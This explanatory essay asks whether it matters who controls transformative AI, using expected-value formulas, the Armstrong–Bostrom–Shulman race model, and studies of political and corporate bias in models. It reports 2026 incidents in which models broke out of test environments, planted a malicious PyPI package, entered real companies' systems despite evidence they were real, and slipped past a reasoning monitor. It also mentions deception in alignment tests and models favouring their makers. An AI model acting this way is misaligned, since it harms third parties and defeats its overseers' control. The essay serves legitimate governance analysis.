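# Whether It Matters Who Controls Transformative AI, and What They Want

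## What the question asks, and how to calculate an answer

Who controls a powerful AI, and what that group wants from it, are questions in AI governance, the study of how societies steer AI development. They come up most often in discussions of the race among states and companies to build the most capable systems first. Much of that discussion assumes that it matters a great deal who wins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote US president Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a 2024 recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the US start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI on a par with the most competent humans. They worry that such a race could end with no human winner.

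The question is easier to handle in a simplified form. Suppose two groups, A and B, are equally able to build an AI that would reshape the world, and one of them will direct the first such system. How different would the world be if B directed it instead of A? The difference can be enormous or almost zero, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to tell which.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI that could do most jobs better than people would count, unlike a better search engine. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which sought a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that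 most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. To illustrate the scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compresses the century after 1925 into ten years, which puts the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to bring progress at about that rate.

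The controlling group, or principal, is the people or institution whose instructions the builders make the AI follow, such as a company's board or a government that has taken over the company. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also uses the word "principal" when it describes the usual picture of AI as a "principal-agent problem", in which humans (the principals) build AI systems (the agents) to act in their interest.

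Alignment here means that the AI reliably does what its controlling group wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. An AI that hunts down dissidents because a dictator told it to is aligned in this sense. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) similarly calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano counts an assistant as aligned even if it buys apples in the mistaken belief that the operator prefers them to oranges. That definition is too generous for predicting outcomes, since the operator did not get oranges, so "reliably does" has to cover competence as well as motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also allows for wider senses, in which an AI can be misaligned with its users or with society as a whole. The dictator's AI is misaligned in the widest of these senses. The narrow sense is more useful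 here because the calculation has to separate what the dictator wants from whether the AI does it.

Loss of control means that the AI pursues aims no controlling group chose, and no one can stop it. For example, a system might run a company's data centres, copy itself elsewhere, and keep operating after every order to shut down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how bad they could be.

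A controlling group's stated goals are what it publicly says it will use the AI for, and its actual goals are what it would use the AI for once it could. A company might promise to share the gains with everyone, then keep them once it had a system no rival could match. Small gaps between what groups say and what they do already exist. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20% of its secured computing power to its "Superalignment" team, which it disbanded in 2024. A broken pledge may have been sincere, since priorities change, but a forecast should still rest on what the group will do.

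The last assumption is that the groups are equally capable. Real groups differ in talent, money and chips, so if the world went better under A than under B, the reason might be that A had better engineers. Assuming that the groups are equally able to build the AI rules out skill as an explanation, so any remaining difference must come from their goals or conduct. Equally able groups may still differ in how careful they are, because a group that knows how to test a system can decide to skip the tests.

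### The formula

The value of group *i* winning is

**V_i = a_i·u_i + (1 − a_i)·m**

where a_i is the probability that the AI does what group *i* wants, u_i is the value of the world if it does, and m is the value of the world after a loss of control. Actual goals determine u_i. Stated goals affect it only so far as they are true, or so far as somebody can hold the group to them.

Before any group has won, the expected value of the outcome is the sum of p_i·V_i over all groups, where p_i is the probability that group *i* wins and V_i is the value of the outcome if it does. For two equally able groups, each p_i is near one half, unless one of them goes faster by cutting corners.

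To illustrate with invented numbers, we can score the world from 0 to 100. A's use of the AI would produce a world scoring 80, B's use one scoring 40, and a loss of control one scoring 0.

| Probability that the AI does what its group wants (a) | Value if A wins | Value if B wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

A's goals are twice as good as B's in every row, but the chance that anybody's goals have an effect shrinks from the top row to the bottom. When both groups have the same a, the difference between them is a·(u_A − u_B). The term with m cancels, so how bad a runaway AI would be doesn't affect this comparison.

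The same numbers can be used to roughly compare the value of improving A's odds of winning with the value of making AI more reliable for both groups. If the odds start even, moving ten percentage points of winning chance from B to A raises the expected outcome by 3.6 points when a is 0.9, and by 0.4 when a is 0.1. Raising a by 0.1 for both groups adds 6 points in either case. Greater reliability is therefore worth about 1.7 times as much as better odds for A when AI is mostly obedient, and 15 times as much when it mostly isn't. The ranking reverses if B's world is worth 0 instead of 40 and a is 0.9, since better odds for A then add 7.2 points and greater reliability adds 4.

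*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) presents a similar model. It approximates the value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. When m is 0, a·u is the same kind of product, applied to one group's victory instead of the whole world's prospects. The paper's illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F. With those figures, an extra percentage point of F does eight times as much good as an extra point of S. Similarly, if every likely winner would use its power poorly, improving that use does more good than improving the AI's obedience.

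Forethought adds that from many points of view a takeover by misaligned AI would be very unlikely to have literally zero value, so m = 0 is a simplification. It also gives an example in which averaging too early produces the wrong answer. The world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Multiplying the average chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.8) by the average F (0.1) gives a future worth 8% of the best feasible one. Calculating the value of each case first and then averaging gives 9.6%. Caution and decent purposes may well go together in AI projects too, which is a reason to calculate V_i for each group before combining the results.

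All of this assumes that somebody wins in a sense that matters. Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, doubts this for most technologies. Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity today. If AI spreads like that, u_A and u_B describe nearly the same world, and the swap changes little whatever the value of a. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. On the "dominance" doctrine, the first actor gains overwhelming superiority, so the gap between u_A and u_B can be very large. On the "extinction" doctrine, humanity probably loses control, so a is close to 0. On the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks without remaking the world, and the winner does not get the kind of prize that people expect from a race.

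Alexander sees an awkward link between the first two. He argues that the race has a single finishing line only if AI improves itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes unbridgeable overnight, and in that case nobody has time to debug the system between one level and the next. The winner's identity would then matter in just the cases where the winner is least likely to stay in charge. I expect the link is looser, because a lead could also become decisive over several years, which would leave time for testing.

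### Where a group's identity enters

The obvious place for groups to differ is u_i, the use a group makes of an obedient AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse list human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" as a danger separate from takeover by the AI. They reject the common view that we either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and use it to solve our other problems, which would mean that u_i hardly varies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect large benefits from advanced AI provided that it is aligned with human goals and that people use it for good.

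The group's identity also affects a_i, because the AI's obedience depends partly on what the group does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that loss of control could result from deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems. A group also chooses which critical systems its AI may access, whether the AI can use the internet or cloud computing, and what it may do without asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these choices as important influences on the risk of losing control.

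When the groups differ in both respects, the gap between them splits into two parts:

**V_A − V_B = ā·(u_A − u_B) + (a_A − a_B)·(ū − m)**

The bars mark the average of the two groups. The first part is the effect of their goals and the second is the effect of their conduct, and these effects can favor different groups. If the scores remain 80 and 40, with m at 0, but A is reckless (a_A = 0.4) and B is careful (a_B = 0.9), A's victory is worth 32 and B's is worth 36, so B is the better winner despite having worse aims. With these scores, A's victory is worth less than B's whenever A's AI is less than half as likely as B's to do what it is told.

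Rivalry is the remaining route, and it can do damage whoever wins. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how developers racing to be first may spend less on safety research, refuse to delay for testing, and reject control methods that slow the system down. If rivalry lowers both groups' a from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected outcome in the example falls from 54 to 36, even though neither group's goals have changed. Who the groups are matters because it determines how much each fears losing to the other, an effect that formal race models make precise.

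Raising a improves the outcome of group i's victory only if u_i is greater than m. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this as a dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*. A misaligned AI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one gives whoever controls it more power than any current technology does. If a group would use that power to build a world worse than the one a runaway AI would create, then making AI more obedient makes that group's victory worse.

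Real outcomes are also unlikely to divide cleanly into an obedient branch and a runaway branch. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) describes a bargain in which "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Both get what they want, at everyone else's expense. Anyone using the formula can count this as a loss of control, but a more scrupulous Bob would have refused the bargain, so a_i should reflect Bob's values as well as u_i.

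### Whose judgement the scores express

The scores depend on who assigns them. A loyal member of B might score B's world at 80 and A's at 40, and at a = 0.9 the swap would still move the outcome by 36 points, but in the other direction. Somebody equally content under either group would score both at 60 and find that the swap changes nothing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the same difficulty about giving an AI "our" values, since people have to agree on what those are first and often don't.

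Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to proceed: arguing that a particular standard is correct; assuming a standard and seeing what follows, perhaps repeating this with others; or staying roughly neutral and looking for changes that people with many different values would all have reason to want. They prefer the third. The formula suits the second method, since readers can put in their own scores, but it also yields a result of the third kind, because everyone who thinks both groups' worlds are better than a loss of control gains from an increase in a, however they rank A and B.

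Coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, attempts to set a standard that doesn't belong to any particular group. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves better, so far as most of them would then want the same things. On this standard, u_i measures how close group *i* would come to that outcome. The weak point is the condition that most people would want the same things. Whether well-informed people would still disagree about long-run values is itself disputed, but if they did, there might be no shared answer on exactly the matters where A and B differ.

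It would be hard to defend letting only those competing for control of AI score the outcomes, because everyone bears the risk. Bostrom and colleagues mention a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk; by ordinary norms of fairness, she is owed a share of the benefits. Outsiders may also be able to act on their own scores. The essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that countries, some with nuclear weapons, might take extreme measures against an aligned AI simply because it was not aligned with their values.

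Some people will want to score how a group came to power as well as what it did afterwards. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* argues that a project that gathers enough power to take over the world does something illegitimate whatever its intentions, even if many of the people it disempowers end up happy with the result. A reader who agrees might take 20 points off both worlds. The gap between A and B would still be 40 points, but the case for an outcome in which neither wins alone would be stronger.

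## Whether the AI carries out its controllers' goals at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, define a superintelligence as an AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it makes no difference who builds the first one, because nobody can give it the goals they want it to have. If they are right, a_i is close to 0 for every group, and the winner's goals hardly affect the outcome. Using the earlier scores of 80 for A's world and 40 for B's, if each group's AI has a 1% chance of doing what the group wants, the expected scores differ by only 0.4 points.

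### Why every builder might get the same disaster

The argument has six steps, which appear in Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025):

1. Engineers grow modern AI without designing its goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs are good. Nobody can look at the weights and tell how the system will behave in a new situation, just as parents can't predict a child's behaviour from its DNA.
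2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, and it did so by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. An AI that learned to win human approval might similarly find, once it had enough power, that drugging people into looking happy works better than helping them.
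3. An AI that learns to succeed at hard tasks also learns persistence. When OpenAI's o1 model faced a hacking exercise in which one server had failed to start, it found an open port, started the server itself and finished the job.
4. Few of the goals that training might produce leave room for people. The AI need not be hostile. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, and most of them wish orangutans no harm.
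5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. It could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technologies that nobody had foreseen.
6. The builders get no second try. The faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, and the faults in a superintelligence might appear only once it was strong enough to prevent repairs.

Every step concerns how AI is built or how powerful it is. None depends on the builder's character, so Yudkowsky and Soares apply their conclusion to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". A charity would lose control in the same way as a dictator. The conclusion assumes that the builders use something like present techniques with something like present understanding. It would not apply to a group that had discovered how to choose an AI's goals, but if the groups are equally capable, that group's rivals would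 also know how to choose them.

The claim about identity holds even if nobody dies, because it wouldn't matter who had made a superintelligence that ignored its makers and ran the world tolerably well. But the claim requires a near-total failure to set the AI's goals, since at a = 0.5 half of the difference between A's world and B's remains. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) observes that the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will progress and differ over whether the operators will stay in control. Anyone who wants a country to win the race for the sake of its values is therefore assuming that a is fairly high.

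### Replies to the argument

Kraus, who reviewed the book for the law and security site Lawfare, thinks the book's argument depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what would happen before anyone built one.

To argue that alignment is difficult, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Kraus replies that such comparisons can support either side. Nuclear weapons, for example, were developed from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would be developed from mostly harmless chat assistants. Kraus adds that AI developers can pause, check the results and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. Kraus's main hope is that AI systems will help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would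 already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to be useful and still safe enough to use.

A misaligned AI might also fail to take over, since great intelligence does not guarantee great power. Biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check everything a stronger one writes for signs of malice. Billions of other capable AI agents might stand in its way, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude against humanity. If people can stop a disobedient AI, one failure no longer decides the outcome, because they can correct the AI and try again.

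Kraus's third question is about the years before superintelligence. In the book's fictional takeover, a company does no real safety testing on an AI named Sable, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. Kraus expects visible accidents to happen before any such takeover and to provoke a reaction. Developers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a method that works on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that could. Their objection is strongest if AI abilities jump suddenly at some threshold, and Kraus points out that nobody knows whether they will.

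In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that an AI having odd goals doesn't mean it would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad grants that power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, but denies that the AI would therefore do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals too, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter as well. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. For disaster to follow, the AI must care so little about people that it would accept disempowering all of them to achieve its goals.

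Thorstad tested this by asking GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. Asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of how it will act. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found excuses for price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

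None of these replies shows that alignment will work, but they allow for a value of a well above 0. They also make a depend on the builder, since some groups might skip monitoring, tight security or patient testing.

### How far makers' wishes reach their models

Present-day chatbots show how much of a maker's outlook gets into a model, though they can't settle whether anyone could choose a superintelligence's goals. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically important people, in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then judged how favourably the description portrayed the person. The design avoids asking for opinions directly, because models answer such questions inconsistently.

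In the 2024 preprint of the study, Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. This comparison can't separate the effect of the maker's country from that of the language of the question, which is also strong. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 political issues. DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government where most of the others opposed it, but changing the language of the prompt changed answers more than any other technique in the study.

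A slant could come from the text a model learns from or from post-training, when developers shape how it responds. To separate the two, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven small models before and after post-training. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China. Afterwards, its odds of siding with China were about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side. The three Western models turned against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. But a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly in China's favour.

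The strongest evidence that models carry out somebody's wishes comes from censorship. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general weakness in the Chinese models can't explain all of it.

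China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often, came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. If the rules did cause them, the company that trains a model may not be the group that really controls it, since a government can make the company retrain it.

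Even when a restriction gets into a model, it may not work as its designers intended. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models refused far more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or fictional place. They were especially likely to refuse to help organise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. But they also refused some harmless criticism, and the strictest models weren't the hardest to trick.

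Some models also favour the companies that made them. In a preregistered experiment, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own makers than on the other companies. On a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 is total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models from steering users towards an agenda, so the company either wanted this favouritism despite its rules or failed to prevent it. A company could also deliberately plant a hidden loyalty in its models. *Value Leakage* (2026), which used different questions, reports that Claude models favoured Anthropic, GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned against Google,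 a result Google is very unlikely to have intended.

A model can defer to its maker without anyone telling it to. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model to name a side in the Israel–Palestine conflict in one word. It searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel", though nothing in its standing instructions mentioned Musk's views. Willison guessed that it did this because it had inferred whose product it was. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to rely on its own analysis.

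*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports that guess. Researchers told models which company had made them, sometimes falsely, and the models preferred whichever company was named. Such loyalty wouldn't be much use to a controlling group if a rival could redirect it just by telling the model that someone else had made it.

Outsiders also shape models. Fortune (2026) describes a study that found more than three million Chinese-language documents matching state-coordinated media in an open training dataset. Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from this media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of material makes models more favorable toward the institutions and leaders it promotes. An American company's model may therefore reflect some of the Chinese government's preferences without the company's consent.

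A maker's influence on its model is hardest to find in requests for help gaining power, where it would matter most. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on 576 such requests, varying the nationality of the user and of whoever stood to lose. Both groups of models were more willing to help others take power from the US than to help Americans take power from others, so the American models did not favour their makers' country. The bias was small, with refusal rates on the two sides of the US–China divide differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. The models refused 41% of requests to take power from a whole society and 14% of requests to take it from one person. A controlling group that aimed to take power from a whole society would probably want to retrain a model before relying on it.

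A model's values also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models, made while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the models' priorities stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its country preferences between tasks most often, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed least. A group that approves of its AI's choices in one task may therefore not approve of them in another.

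The studies show that makers and governments can push a model in a chosen direction. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept these findings, because a slant in a chatbot's answers is very different from a goal that survives when the system is powerful. For a controlling group, the harder question is whether a model stays within its instructions when working alone on a difficult task.

### The failures of 2026

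In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

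According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, each model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine, in an exercise that an outside partner had built. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. Claude Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

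In July Anthropic said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September after rerunning the Mythos 5 case from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

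Nobody at Anthropic wanted any of this, and the company had not found any sign of it in its tests before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta also reported models escaping from their test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same kind of failure at rival companies supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the problem lies in the method the companies share. The models' persistence also supports this view, and resembles o1's behaviour with the broken server on a larger scale.

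Other details fit their argument less well. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, hid their actions or worked with other AIs. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about those figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation. A monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor, like the model, found that reasoning convincing.

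In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The company's own tests caught the problem before release, but the episode still counts against the idea that obedience improves automatically with each version, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before.

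These events show that *a* is somewhere between 0 and 1 for present systems, which is too imprecise to determine how much a controlling group's goals matter. They also show that two companies with similar abilities can respond differently to similar problems.

### Stopping before a dangerous step

A group that can halt its own project has a higher a_i than an equally skilled group that can't, whatever either wants to do with the AI. When a test goes badly, the group that can stop has time to find out why, while the other carries on with a system it has reason to distrust. So who controls the AI matters even if Yudkowsky and Soares are largely right about present methods, provided the extra time is enough to improve those methods.

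In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic maintained that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI's pause doesn't necessarily make it the more careful company, since its agents had just hacked Hugging Face and it had more to fix. But Anthropic withdrew its explanation of its own incidents only weeks after expressing this confidence, which suggests that a company willing to stop when it sees danger may still fail to see it.

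Detecting the danger requires good tests and, preferably, outside evaluators. Anthropic's first search missed the evidence of its fourth incident, which the company found later while gathering records to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information, which makes it harder for managers to withhold bad news.

It also helps to decide beforehand what result would justify stopping. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, so staff could point to an existing rule when GPT-6 Astra approached that level. A rule like this forces a decision, but the company can still decide to go ahead. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it released Astra at the Critical level with much stronger protections.

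Somebody must then have the authority to halt the work and enough technical understanding to know when to do so. A single leader who follows the research closely can stop a project quickly. A committee that meets every few months, with members who can't interpret the tests, may not recognise when to stop, and this applies to governments in Beijing and Washington as much as to companies. But a single leader who is impatient can also overrule everyone who wants to wait. The safest arrangement for this purpose would let any one of several people stop the project and require all of them to agree before it restarts.

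Finally, the group has to be able to withstand the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a bad time to tell investors that the next product will be late. A group with steady funding or a large lead can wait longer, but equally capable groups don't have large leads over each other.

OpenAI's pause disproves the simplest version of the common claim that no group could stop while an equal rival continued. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company had halted much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. On September 3 OpenAI began releasing a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It shelved GPT-6.1 but had released GPT-6.2 by November. But these stops were short, and losing a few weeks then did not mean losing control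 of the future, so they are poor evidence about whether a company would stop for a year with a decisive prize in reach. Anthropic calls for "a coordinated, verifiable approach" to slowing frontier AI development, under which no company would have to stop alone.

The earlier formula can show whether a longer pause would be worthwhile. Suppose A pauses while B carries on as before. The pause makes A's AI more reliable but lowers A's chance of winning from 50%. A scores its own world at 80 and a loss of control at 0. The last column shows how low A's chance of winning can fall before the pause makes the expected outcome worse by A's scores.

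| Reliability of A's AI before and after the pause | A's score for B's world | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 | 19% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 28% |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 40 | 45% |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 0 | 47% |

When AI is unreliable and a pause would help a great deal, A can give up more than half of its chance of winning and still be better off. Even if A thinks B's world would be worthless, it can give up about two fifths. When AI is already reliable, a pause isn't worthwhile if it lowers A's chance of winning by more than a few percentage points. So a sensible group could pause while an equally matched rival continued, but mainly when pausing fixes a serious fault.

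If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no pause of practical length would raise *a* by much, and a group that stops alone only changes who builds the system that kills everyone. They therefore propose an international treaty that would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Under such a treaty, a group's identity would matter mainly because it would affect whether the group signed and complied honestly.

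## How a difference in goals makes a race between equals dangerous

So far, the reliability of each group's AI has been a fixed number. In a race, the groups choose it, based partly on how much each would mind the other winning. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. In the model, two teams that both know how to build a safe AI can end up building one that is certain to cause a disaster, just because each would rather win than see the other win.

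### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, based on its talent, money and other resources. It then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

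A team gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety, so we can express a lead in months. If total safety would delay a project by 20 months, a lead of 0.1 in capability is a lead of two months.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A group that scores its own world at 80, its rival's at 40 and a disaster at 0, as in the earlier examples, has an enmity of 0.5, because its rival's world is halfway between its own and a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

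Goals affect the race only through enmity (e), so a charity and a dictatorship with the same capability and the same enmity would take the same precautions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give two reasons why enmity might be high. The first is a history of rivalry. They presume that the US would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if Britain had been developing one instead of Germany. The second is a very large prize. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet, since coming second isn't much worse than coming first. A low e can therefore mean that the groups trust each other or that little is at stake.

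### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It prefers to let the leader win when

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

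The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses **s = Δ/e**, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.1, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0% |

When e = 1, a leader that is two months ahead has time for two of the 20 months of precautions it needs. When e = 0.5, it has time for four, because the follower would rather lose than take the extra risk needed to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the follower's safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e when Δ is no more than e. Although the follower never builds its AI, its choice of safety level leaves the two scores level, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious. The choices in the table are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do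 better by changing only its own choice.

The follower takes fewer precautions than the leader in every row. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind also chose unsafe development more often. But a wider lead isn't always safer, because in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, the shared risk between highly hostile states can fall as the weaker one catches up.

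### When neither team is ahead

If the teams are exactly equal, Δ is 0, so Δ/e is 0 for any enmity above 0. Even a slight dislike of the other team winning removes all safety.

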